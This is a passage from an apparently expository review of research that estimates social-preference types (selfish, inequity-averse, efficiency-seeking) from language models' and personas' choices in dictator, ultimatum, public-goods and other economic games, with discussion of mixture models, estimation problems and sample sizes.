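p(x) = exp[s × Q(x) + r × R(x)] / (sum of the same expression over all 11 actions)

The model calculates this once with far-sighted values, which gives p_far, and once with values for the current round only, which gives p_near. The probability of action x is then

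P(x) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − w) × p_far(x) + w × p_near(x)] + ε/11

The researchers combine the resulting likelihood with prior probabilities and use a sampling algorithm to find which preferences and errors are jointly plausible.

### How short-sightedness can pass for selfishness

Suppose two players share a stock for two rounds, and the chooser can take a lot or a little in the first round. Taking a lot leaves less for both players in the second.

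| (own, other) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a lot | (10, 6) | (4, 4) | (14, 10) |
| Take a little | (6, 6) | (7, 7) | (13, 13) |

An efficiency-seeker who considers both rounds takes a little, because the total is then 26 instead of 24. One who considers only the first round takes a lot, because that round's total is then 16 instead of 12. A far-sighted selfish agent also takes a lot, to earn 14 instead of 13. A researcher who assumes that every agent plans ahead would therefore conclude that the short-sighted efficiency-seeker has β below 0.25, when it is 0.5. The researcher would make the same mistake about a short-sighted inequity-averse agent with β = 0.6.

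A one-round choice between (14, 10) and (13, 13) distinguishes the efficiency-seeker, which takes (13, 13), from the selfish agent, which takes (14, 10). Because the games vary in length, the one-round versions can identify the weights and the longer ones can show how far ahead the agent looks.

Errors such as lapses can instead make a selfish agent look slightly generous. Random errors can do the same in the contributions that Bardsley and Moffatt analysed.

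Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known about this problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) estimated preferences together with false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and warned against treating such errors as random noise. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a systematically biased agent as noisy could give worse estimates than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

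But adding errors to the model can't settle what an agent wants, because the researcher has to decide which errors are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, since a planner could ignore the goal and simply produce the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. An agent that perfectly pursues a goal behaves just like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it, and the second description is hardly more complicated.

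Abels and colleagues avoid this by allowing only five errors and by choosing priors that favour far-sighted, precise agents. When the data are ambiguous, their method will therefore tend to attribute a low contribution to a lack of concern for the partner. They acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors together does not guarantee a unique way to separate them.

### How well the estimates match the instructions

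Across all four weights, the correlation between the instructed and estimated values was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the tests. The method recovered extreme instructions well. In the games, the estimated a averaged 0.05 for personas told to ignore others' payoffs and 0.93 for those told to care only about others' payoffs.

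The method recovered intermediate instructions less well. Personas with an intended m of one third and one half had almost the same average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. The high correlations are therefore mostly evidence that the method can tell very different personas apart.

The intended numbers are also the researchers' own translation of the prompts. One persona has equal intended weights on money and the environment, but under its prompt the environment should receive "particularly strong consideration". If its estimated e were above one half, the model might be following the prompt's wording. The study used only one wording per persona, so it cannot show how much the wording affects the results.

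The persona told to care only about the environment had an estimated e of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. Either the agents followed the instruction less closely in that game, or the utility and planning model described their choices poorly.

### Predicting new choices and new games

The researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. The fitted model predicted these choices better than one that kept the instructed weights and estimated only the errors. The gap between the instructed and estimated weights therefore reflects real regularities in how the agents behave.

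A model that estimated the weights but assumed almost perfect choices also predicted worse, though it is a weak baseline because nobody expects these agents to choose perfectly. The published comparisons do not include the model economists use for people, which has estimated weights and a single choice precision. They show that a model must allow for some error, but not how much discounting, one-step planning or repetition improves its predictions.

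Abels and colleagues then used the parameters estimated in one game to predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions of the chosen number were at least as accurate as those that assumed the agent followed its instructions perfectly. The main exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the common-pool dilemma, and of Muse's play in the public goods game from its common-pool choices. Parameters estimated in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other games, perhaps because that dilemma has something in common with each. If an agent's instructions are secret, watching it play one game is therefore a reasonable way to predict its choices in another, at least when the games offer the same kinds of outcomes and the partner's rule is known.

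### Why the tests predict play poorly

The 15 tests include the dictator menus from Zurich, several other published measures of social preferences and some new choices about the environment. On these tests, all three models in the control condition weighted their own money and the other person's about equally and put almost no weight on the gap. This makes α and β both about one half, so the models would be classified as efficiency-seeking. In the games, the same models put little weight on the gap, and their weight on the other person's money, a, was close to zero. They would be classified as selfish there because α and β were both near zero.

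The evidence for selfishness is clearest in the public goods game, where Muse and Qwen earned a lot and left their partners with little. In the other two games, a selfish agent often helps its partner by accident, because it also loses if the threshold is missed or the stock is overused.

Short-sightedness can't explain the difference. The researchers used the test results to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for, and still underestimated how much the models earned for themselves. They suspect that the tests measure preferences separately, while the games force them into conflict. The partner may also matter, because in the games it follows a rule stated in the prompt, and a model might treat it as a program rather than a person whose earnings count. Describing the partner as a human but keeping its rule would test this.

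The analysis of the tests may explain some of the difference in environmental weights. Several tests involve no other person, only a choice between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause. In these tests, the utility function counts every token kept at the full weight m, even if the persona was told that its own payoff doesn't matter. Such a persona has no reason to keep the tokens, but giving them away is counted as environmental concern. This could help explain why personas meant to care only about money had an average m of 0.63 in the tests, compared with 0.98 in the games. It can't explain why the models appeared selfish only in the games, because that difference concerns the other player's payoff.

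Other experiments have found similar gaps. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities. A utility ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the others with 94 percent accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 77 percent. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so the prize did have some effect on their work.

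The format of a test can also create or hide a gap between a model's stated values and its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the stated values of 24 models with their choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the questions about values brought the two much closer together. Allowing them in the scenarios as well made the correlation roughly zero or negative, because many models kept answering "it depends".

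### Hiding the labels to test a mixture model

Abels and colleagues estimate a separate set of parameters for every combination of model, persona and game, and these sets share nothing. Their method therefore has no type shares or posterior type probabilities, and it isn't a mixture model of subjects. The only mixture in it is between far-sighted and short-sighted decisions by the same agent. Because the researchers know which persona made every choice, though, their data could test a mixture model:

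1. Divide each persona's plays into blocks of, say, 20 games and treat each block as a subject.
2. Remove the persona labels and fit mixture models with different numbers of types.
3. Assign each subject to its most probable type.
4. Restore the labels, match each type to the persona it fits best, and count the correct assignments.

The count should also penalise a model that finds too few types. Suppose the selfish, inequity-averse and efficiency-seeking personas have ten subjects each, and the mixture model merges the selfish and efficiency-seeking ones. If each type can match only one persona, 20 of the 30 assignments are correct. The adjusted Rand index instead measures how well the model groups pairs of subjects, together if they share a persona and apart if they don't. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random grouping and 0.55 in this example. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated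 Personality* (2025) used this index to check whether clustering could recover five personality profiles from a model's answers. No published study appears to have done this for social preferences.

Economists and psychologists already run a similar check with simulated people. *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* simulated 100 agents from each candidate model and checked whether the fitting procedure identified the right model. It then simulated 5,000 agents from the best model, and the estimated parameters correlated above 0.80 with the true ones. Bruhin and colleagues tested their three-type model with simulated selfish subjects in much the same way. Language models with personas are a more realistic test because, unlike simulated agents, they don't follow the researcher's equations exactly.

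A failure would be harder to interpret, since either the mixture model or the persona could be the cause. Fitting each persona separately, with the labels visible, would help distinguish the two. If two personas still get the same estimated weights, a mixture model shouldn't be expected to tell them apart. A classifier trained on labelled examples gives another benchmark. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), such a classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a post or comment in 32.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. It still misidentified about two thirds of the texts, but a single post contains much less information than 20 games.

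Some personas defined by their attitude to risk would be easy to recover. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents cautious, neutral or risky personas and had them choose among nine numbered locations. Higher-numbered locations brought larger rewards but more attacks by a predator. The average choice was 3.1 for cautious agents, 4.5 for neutral agents and 7.2 for risky agents, with standard deviations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. If agents' average choices are roughly normally distributed within each group, a simple cut-off would misclassify about one in six of the cautious and neutral agents, but almost none of the risky ones.

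The agents then chose in pairs, and Okada and colleagues compared three models of each agent's behaviour. The model that gives some weight to the partner's preferred location fitted best for 53 percent of agents and 68 percent of people. The prompts described only attitudes to risk, so there are no true values to check these percentages against. Okada and colleagues also fitted each agent separately, so two agents with the same instructions could be classified differently because of noise or luck with the predator.

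The indifferent profile would be particularly useful in a hidden-label test. An agent that follows it effectively chooses at random, so a good mixture model should assign it to a separate type with very low choice precision. However, passing the test would show only that the method can find differences as stark as those in the prompts, and the differences between models without personas may be much smaller.

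### Simulating people without stable preferences

A persona can also describe a preference by listing choices that a person made. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* took this approach in October 2026. Social Value Orientation (SVO) summarises six allocation choices as an angle:

SVO = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

An angle of 0 degrees means that the chooser maximised their own payoff, and 45 degrees means that they treated both payoffs alike. The researchers took 56 sets of answers from people who had also played a Centipede Game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75 percent of a growing pot. Passing at the final turn gives both players nothing in one version and an equal split in the other. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026)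 reports the human experiment, in which 164 people played the first version and 162 the second. Those who departed from purely self-interested play tended to have more prosocial SVO scores.

Eight models played both versions, first without a profile and then with each of the 56. The prompt listed the person's six choices, the angle and a label for their type. The researchers weighted each profile by how often it occurred among the human players. These weights were not chosen to fit behaviour in the game being predicted, as Horton and colleagues' were, so the comparison is a fairer test.

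The profiles reduced the average error in the probability of taking the pot from 0.32 to 0.24 in the first version and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the second. The best models had errors of about 0.1. Even so, in the first version, an agent that tossed a coin at every turn came closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models.

The models also responded sensibly to the profiles. At the third turn of the fair-split version, the fitted probability of taking the pot fell from 70 percent for an SVO of 8 degrees to 35 percent for an SVO of 37 degrees, both common values among the human players. At the last turn of the other version, where passing destroys the pot, more prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely, which would not happen if the models had only learned that prosocial people pass.

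The models had no comparably stable SVO of their own. Reversing the order of the options changed their scores, and their scores without a profile did not predict how they played without one. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't need stable social preferences to simulate people, as long as it can work out what someone with a given profile would do. The results support this view for the models that improved most, but don't show how the models do it. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the best match to people in the fair-split version, yet it nearly always failed a question about the game's payoffs. It may have relied on the label in the prompt more than on the payoffs, and removing the label would test that.

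Averaging over profiles can also hide the types they were meant to supply. The study averages the probability of taking the pot over all profiles, separately at each turn. Suppose half the players always take and half always pass. If they are paired at random, a quarter of games match two passers and reach the end. If every player instead took with the average probability of one half at each turn, only 1 game in 64 would have the six passes needed to reach the end. To predict where games end, a simulation has to keep each player's profile fixed for the whole game.

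## Different models as the subjects

With personas, one model makes all the choices, and only the prompts differ. A researcher can instead keep the prompt fixed and treat each model as a subject. This is closer to the human studies, because nobody has written the preferences into the instructions. A model can also answer far more menus than a human subject can. But the number of models available to test is limited, and many of them are closely related.

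### Estimating weights for ten models

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave a dictator game to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three came from Mistral, three from Microsoft's Phi 4 series, two from Meta's Llama 4 series, and one each from Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. In the game, the model offers another player a fraction p of a pot. If the other player refuses, the model keeps the whole pot, so a refusal never lowers the model's payoff.

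Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time. Most of the other models offered close to half the pot when they played the game themselves. Offers depended on the model's role but almost not at all on the size of the pot. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44 percent when the prompt made it "Player A" and about 1 percent when the prompt asked it to advise Player A. The adviser's prompt also stated that Player A wanted as many points as possible, so the model may just have been following an instruction when it made the low offer.

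To estimate the weights, the researchers set the pot to 1 and assumed that an offer of p has the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p), if p is at most one half

v(p) = (1 − p) + α(2p − 1), if p is at least one half

This is the utility function used throughout, except that the paper's α is β here and its β is −α. The model then uses the logit rule to choose among offers spaced 10 percentage points apart, with a choice precision of 1/λ, where λ is the amount of noise. The table gives the values of β, α and λ that make each model's offers most probable, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

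| Model | Weight when ahead (β) | Weight when behind (α) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | −1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | −2.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | −1.75 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | −1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | −1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | −1.72 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | −2.09 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | −1.82 | 0.31 |
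| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | −3.30 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never varied. The researchers cite a meta-analysis in which the averages for people are equivalent to about 0.42 and −0.49. They conclude that all the estimated models except Maverick are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

Most of these numbers are strange if taken literally. A chooser with β = 1.81 puts a weight of −0.81 on its own payoff when ahead, so it would throw away its own money to reduce its lead. The experiment doesn't test this, because the chooser can't give up money without the other player receiving it.

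Offers in this game cannot determine α, β and λ separately. Up to an equal split, v(p)/λ rises by (2β − 1)/λ for each unit of p, and beyond that point it falls by (1 − 2α)/λ. The probabilities depend only on these two slopes, so changing the weights α and β can offset a change in λ. For Mistral v0.3, the slopes are 7.8 and 12.8. The published values produce these slopes, but so do β = 0.89, α = −0.14 and λ = 0.1, and so do β = 0.69, α = 0.18 and λ = 0.05. The last set describes an altruistic type, because both weights are positive. The published standard errors are small, but a search that starts from the same values each time could produce small standard errors even when many other values fit equally well.

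The offers show whether β is above or below one half, because that determines whether the value rises or falls as the offer approaches an equal split. β is above one half for eight models and below it for Maverick and Gemma 3. The human average is also below one half, which gives some support for a difference between most of these models and the average person, though the size of that difference is unknown.

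This game has a fixed total, so it cannot be used to detect efficiency-seeking. The estimator also works in logarithms, which forces α to be negative and so rules out altruistic and efficiency-seeking types regardless of the data.

### Moving the same model's offers

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the offers in three ways, one of which was to disguise the game. In the foreign-exchange version, a trader can sell a currency position to an institutional buyer at a discount of p, and gets full market value if the buyer refuses. The payoffs match those of the dictator game. OLMo 2 offered about half in the original game and roughly a tenth or less in this one. Both Llama 4 models dropped to zero. The disguise didn't always lower offers. Phi 4 still offered about half in one version about selling leftover Japanese yen to an acquaintance.

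The models' explanations suggest that the disguise worked partly by steering them away from the academic literature on bargaining games, which they often mentioned in the original version. But the disguise also changed who receives the money. Many people who would split a windfall with a stranger would not give a bank a 50 percent discount, so the lower offers may not be closer to what the models "really" prefer.

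The researchers also gave the models 60 personas from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. Unlike Horton and colleagues' one-sentence personas, these don't describe what the person wants from the game. The persona explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 percent for any of the other six models in that comparison. If a detailed description of a person hardly changes the offers, the model is probably a more useful subject than the persona in this game.

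Control vectors change the model's internal computation instead of its prompt. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that each processing step passes to the next, and subtracted one set from the other to get the vector. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations during a new game pushed offers towards zero, and subtracting it pushed them towards half. The researchers built the vector from the foreign-exchange game, but it had a larger effect in the original dictator game. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 made fairly equal offers. A sample of models could therefore contain two subjects with the same downloaded parameters but different preferences.

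### Generous offers and the fear of rejection

Some of the generosity may come from misreading the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by writing that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted", although a refusal would have given it the entire pot. It apparently confused the game with the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Removing the option to refuse would show how much of the generosity comes from this confusion.

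In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied the ultimatum game. They varied the stakes from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. They sorted the behaviour of six models into three modes. In "Spock" mode the model tries to maximise its payoff, in "Human" mode it offers a near-equal split, and in "Altruistic" mode it gives away much more than half. The table shows each model's average offer when proposing and the lowest share it would accept when responding.

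| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The researchers identified the modes by reading the offers and the accompanying explanations, so there are no estimated types or posterior probabilities. The modes also aren't tied to particular models, since Gemma 3 shows all three depending on the prompt. According to the paper's regressions, when Gemma 3 plays for itself against another AI, it offers 50 percent of $10 but only 5 percent of $10,000. When it advises a person playing against an AI, it offers essentially nothing out of $10 and about 86 percent of $10,000.

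A wholly selfish proposer can have good reason to be generous. Suppose the proposer thinks that the responder's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one half. An offer of s, up to one half, is then accepted with probability 2s, and the expected payoff is

2s × (1 − s)

This rises all the way to s = 1/2, so the selfish proposer offers exactly half, just as an inequity-averse one might.

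Offers above half are harder to explain this way. Araujo and Uhlig quote an explanation from Mistral that advises a person to keep $1 and give the other player $9, to maximise the chance of getting something. This would earn more on average than an equal split only if the responder refused equal splits more than 80 percent of the time. Many of the other explanations also treat refusal as the main danger and recommend fairness as a way to avoid it.

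The responder data give another reason to doubt that these models are altruistic. An altruistic responder accepts every offer, since refusing takes money from both players, but Mistral demands at least 47 percent on average. In the utility function used here, refusing any smaller share implies an α of about −7, while giving away 62 percent when the other player cannot refuse requires an α of at least one half. Although these figures are averages over varied answers, no single type could produce both. A model could produce both by following a simple rule such as "people reject unfair offers", if it applied the rule to itself when responding and to others when proposing.

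Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much the proposers lose. They assume that human responders refuse offers below 25 percent and that AI responders behave as the model itself does when responding. When playing for itself, GPT-5 mini loses about 8 percent of the best available payoff against an AI and 60 percent against a person. They suggest that training for politeness may explain such losses. Offering too much can cause a large loss, but GPT-5 mini more likely loses against people because it offers too little, since its average offer to them is below the assumed cut-off.

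### A test where equality lowers the total

To find efficiency-seekers, a researcher needs choices in which more equality means less efficiency. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test. A model assigns four workers to four tasks in each of 30 periods. Each task pays in proportion to its size, whoever does it. But the company's revenue from a task is its size times the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19.

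With only the most and least productive workers and two tasks of sizes 30 and 10, giving the larger task to the more productive worker earns the company 30 × 19 + 10 × 1 = 580. The reverse assignment earns 30 × 1 + 10 × 19 = 220. Always choosing the first assignment maximises revenue, but the more productive worker then earns three times as much as the other. Over the whole experiment, equalising the workers' pay costs the company about 30 percent of its maximum revenue. The prompt lists higher revenue and smaller differences in total pay as goals, without ranking them.

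The score rates the final allocation on a scale from 0 (the most equal) to 1 (the highest revenue). Each model completed 18 randomly generated versions of the problem, and reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the 18 scores. A separate competency score checks that the model can pursue either goal when told to, and all but the old Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 0.9. Of the 16 models tested, the table includes the newest from each developer and two others of interest. The most recent models are from November 2025.

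| Model | Score (0 = equality, 1 = efficiency) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Gemini 3 Pro is the only model that leans towards efficiency. The other 15 score below 0.35, and several give up nearly all the extra revenue to equalise pay.

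The average for Claude 4.1 Opus combines two separate groups of runs, one scoring below 0.4 and the other above 0.8. For instance, fourteen runs at 0 and four at 0.84 would give the average and reliability in the table. The split looks like a mixture of an equality-seeking type and an efficiency-seeking type. But the model keeps notes from one period to the next, and a plan it happens to write down early could shape later periods. So 30 consistent decisions may come from one random draw, as in long conversations.

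The model earns nothing itself, so the test has no selfish option and α and β are undefined. The test also measures efficiency by the company's revenue. The workers' combined pay is the same under every assignment, so a model that considered only the workers could equalise their pay without lowering the total. A low score might therefore mean that a model is averse to inequality, or that it gives little weight to a company's revenue. Replacing the company with a fifth person who receives the extra revenue would help separate these explanations.

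Fish and colleagues offer some evidence that differences between models can outweigh small changes in the prompt. In their test of patience, where the model chooses between money now and more money later, they tried 36 different names for the user. Differences between the six models tested explained 97.9 percent of the variation in scores, and the name had no significant effect. They did not run this check on efficiency and equality, and a new name is a much smaller change than the new descriptions that altered dictator-game behaviour in Dong and colleagues' study.

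### Sorting models into groups

A researcher can ask whether one set of preferences would explain the choices of several models, rather than estimating weights. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) did this with answers to moral questions. In October 2024, 39 models rated five statements from 0 to 5, including one about whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. They then repeated the survey 160 times, each time choosing from 100 sets of answers that satisfied a constraint. The constraint worked like a budget, because moving one answer in some direction limited how far the others could move. Changing the constraint is like changing prices.

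A model that picks one set of answers when it could have picked another reveals a preference for the first. If its choices contradict each other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, they cannot all come from maximising one utility function. Seror scored how close each model came to avoiding contradictions and compared the score with those of 1,000 simulated models that chose at random. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 percent of their random counterparts. Chance alone would account for about two, so some of the consistency is real, but most of the models failed the test.

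The grouping used only those seven:

1. Draw 20 choices from each model.
2. Find the largest set of models whose combined choices one utility function could approximately explain, and call it a type.
3. Remove those models and repeat step 2 until every model has a type.
4. Do all of this 500 times and record how often each pair of models shares a type.

Pairs of models shared a type between 24 and 48 percent of the time, averaging about 30 percent. The two Llama models were the most distinct, but the seven models did not split into separate clusters. Seror interprets this as a shared core of moral reasoning with some variation around it.

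An average of 30 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often two samples from the same model would share a type. The seven models would be nearly indistinguishable if that figure were 35 percent and very different if it were 95 percent. Splitting each model's choices in two and treating the halves as separate subjects would provide the comparison. The researcher also set a loose standard for joint consistency, using the level of the least consistent of the seven models. A choice counted as evidence only against alternatives that would have used at most a third of the budget.

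Groups are easier to see in how models respond to a partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models differed little in coordination and competition games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The study sorted the models by how often they cooperated after the other player cooperated or defected.

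| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | unconditional defector |
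| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | anti-reciprocal |

Models that usually return cooperation differ greatly from models that rarely cooperate. The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less convincing. Grudge-holders are supposed to forgive less, but GPT-4.1 is classed as a strict reciprocator even though it forgives less often than Gemini 3 Pro. A mixture model would at least quantify how uncertain such an assignment is.

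Behaviour in the last round is better evidence of preferences, because cooperation can no longer earn anything in return. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate chooses between (3, 3) and (5, 0), and prefers to cooperate only if β is above 0.4. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth and final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish but forward-looking player would. Claude's record doesn't prove that its β is high, however, since a model that copies its partner's last move would also keep cooperating with a cooperative partner.

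Comparisons between the 25 models also need care because the models did not all face the same opponents. The nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other 16 also played one another. Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its four larger models about 70 percent, and some of that gap may come from the difference in opponents. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with more trials listed for the 16 models than for the whole study.

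### How many types a small sample can support

None of these studies fits a mixture model with different AI models as the subjects. If 20 AI models each answered the Zurich menus thousands of times, a researcher could estimate every model's α and β precisely and, if the types were reasonably distinct, classify each model with little doubt. The type shares would still be very uncertain, because more answers from the same 20 models don't add any subjects.

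Suppose two of the 20 models are efficiency-seeking, which makes the estimated share 10 percent. If the models were independent draws from a larger population, the 95 percent confidence interval for that population's share would run from about 1 to 32 percent. The table shows how the interval changes with sample size. Its last column gives the chance that a type with a true share of 10 percent would not appear in the sample.

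| Subjects | Subjects of the type | 95% interval for the share | Chance that a 10% type is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% | 35% |
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% | 12% |
| 40 | 4 | 3% to 24% | 1.5% |
| 160, as in Zurich | 16 | 6% to 16% | practically zero |

In the efficiency test, one of the 16 models favoured efficiency, a share of 6 percent with an interval from 0.2 to 30 percent. With a sample this small, efficiency-seeking models could be extremely rare or make up almost a third of the population.

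The number of models also limits how many types the researcher can identify. Models of the same type will still differ a little, so the researcher needs several of them to distinguish what they share from what is peculiar to one model. If five members per type is a sensible minimum, ten models can support at most two types and 20 at most four, and only if the types are equal in size. With unequal types, two or three is a more realistic limit for 20 models, and 40 might support three or four. The behindness-averse type in Zurich made up about a tenth of the students, and a type with that share would have only about two members among 20 models.

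The usual rules for choosing the number of types don't help much here. AIC and BIC already favoured an extra type in the Zurich data, and with thousands of answers per model they would favour giving every model its own type. The normalized entropy criterion doesn't help much either, because with that many answers the posterior probabilities are close to zero or one, and the entropy is therefore near zero, for almost any number of types. A better approach is to let α and β vary somewhat among models of the same type, so that the evidence for another type depends mainly on the number of models.

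All of this assumes that the models are independent, and they aren't. Of the 25 models in the 38-game comparison, 20 came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The same three developers supplied 15 of the 16 in the efficiency test. The formula for correlated draws also applies to models from one developer. If a sample contains five models from each of four developers, and the correlation between two models from the same developer is 0.5, the 20 models carry as much information as

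20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 6.7

independent ones. The standard error of a 10 percent share rises from 6.7 to 11.6 percentage points. In the extreme case where all models from one developer have the same type, there are really only four subjects. A type with a true share of 10 percent would then be missing from the sample 66 percent of the time, and would appear to have a share of at least 25 percent whenever it was present.

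The similarity between successive models varies by developer. Anthropic's four larger models in the 38-game comparison had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, so on this measure they add little more information than one model would. OpenAI's rates fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4 percent. Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Keeping only one model per developer would remove the near-duplicates, but it would also discard real differences between versions. Researchers can check whether a type depends on one developer by refitting the mixture without each developer's models in turn. If a type disappears when Anthropic's models are left out, the data can't distinguish a general type from the effects of one company's training.

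Leaving out a developer wouldn't reveal dependence caused by shared training data, because the remaining models would have learned from the same text. Seror suggests that the common core in the models' moral answers may simply reflect norms that are widespread in their training text. The same could be true of equal splits, especially as several of the models that Cook and colleagues tested mentioned published research on bargaining when explaining their offers. If every developer trains on the same books, papers and websites, a preference for equality found in 20 models may come from a single influence.

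## What the type shares are shares of

When economists estimate type shares for people, each share is a fraction of the people in the sample, however many types the model has. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) fitted a three-type model to data from an earlier experiment and found that 33 percent of the sample put no detectable weight on the other player's payoff, whether they were ahead or behind. That figure depends on the number of types. The normalized entropy criterion favored two types, while the integrated completed likelihood favored three.

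With language models, the subject could be an answer, a conversation, a prompt, a persona or a whole model. The table compares the subjects researchers have used. Most of these studies did not estimate type shares, so the last column shows what a selfish share of 30 percent would mean for each study's subjects.

| Study | Subject | Choices per subject | Types | Meaning of a 30 percent selfish share |
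|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruhin and colleagues | a student | 117 per session | estimated | 30 percent of the students |
| Wang and colleagues, single games | one run of one game | 1 | none | 30 percent of reruns of one prompt |
| Chawla and colleagues | one answer | 1 | estimated | 30 percent of answers, pooled over wordings |
| Dong and colleagues | one of 40 descriptions of a game | one or more at each of many payoff levels | none | 12 of the 40 descriptions |
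| Horton and colleagues | a persona on one model | 100 in each of six games | assigned | the weight that the own-payoff persona needs for the mix to match people |
| Abels and colleagues | a persona on one model in one game | up to 1,400 plays of 1 to 5 rounds | assigned | about 7 of the 24 personas that the researchers wrote |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | a model | 400 or 680 menus, each in both orders | none; one risk parameter per model | about 4 of the 12 models, if the menus had been dictator games |

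The human study is the only one in the table that both estimates the types and observes each subject many times.

### One representative agent or a whole population

The appropriate unit for type shares depends partly on what a model's answers represent. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes three possibilities. The model might be a single representative agent, whose answers correspond to the most common human response. It might represent the whole human population, with each answer a random draw from the range of human behaviour. Or it might be a collection of identities, with the prompt determining which one appears.

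If the model is a representative agent, it has one type, and any variation in its answers is noise. If it stands in for a population, 30 percent selfish answers would suggest that 30 percent of people are selfish. If it is a collection of identities, the share depends on the prompts. Liang cites experiments by Mei and co-authors (2024) in which a model playing the ultimatum game accepted as little as $1 out of $100 when told to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. A researcher could get almost any share of selfish responders by changing the proportions of mathematicians and legislators.

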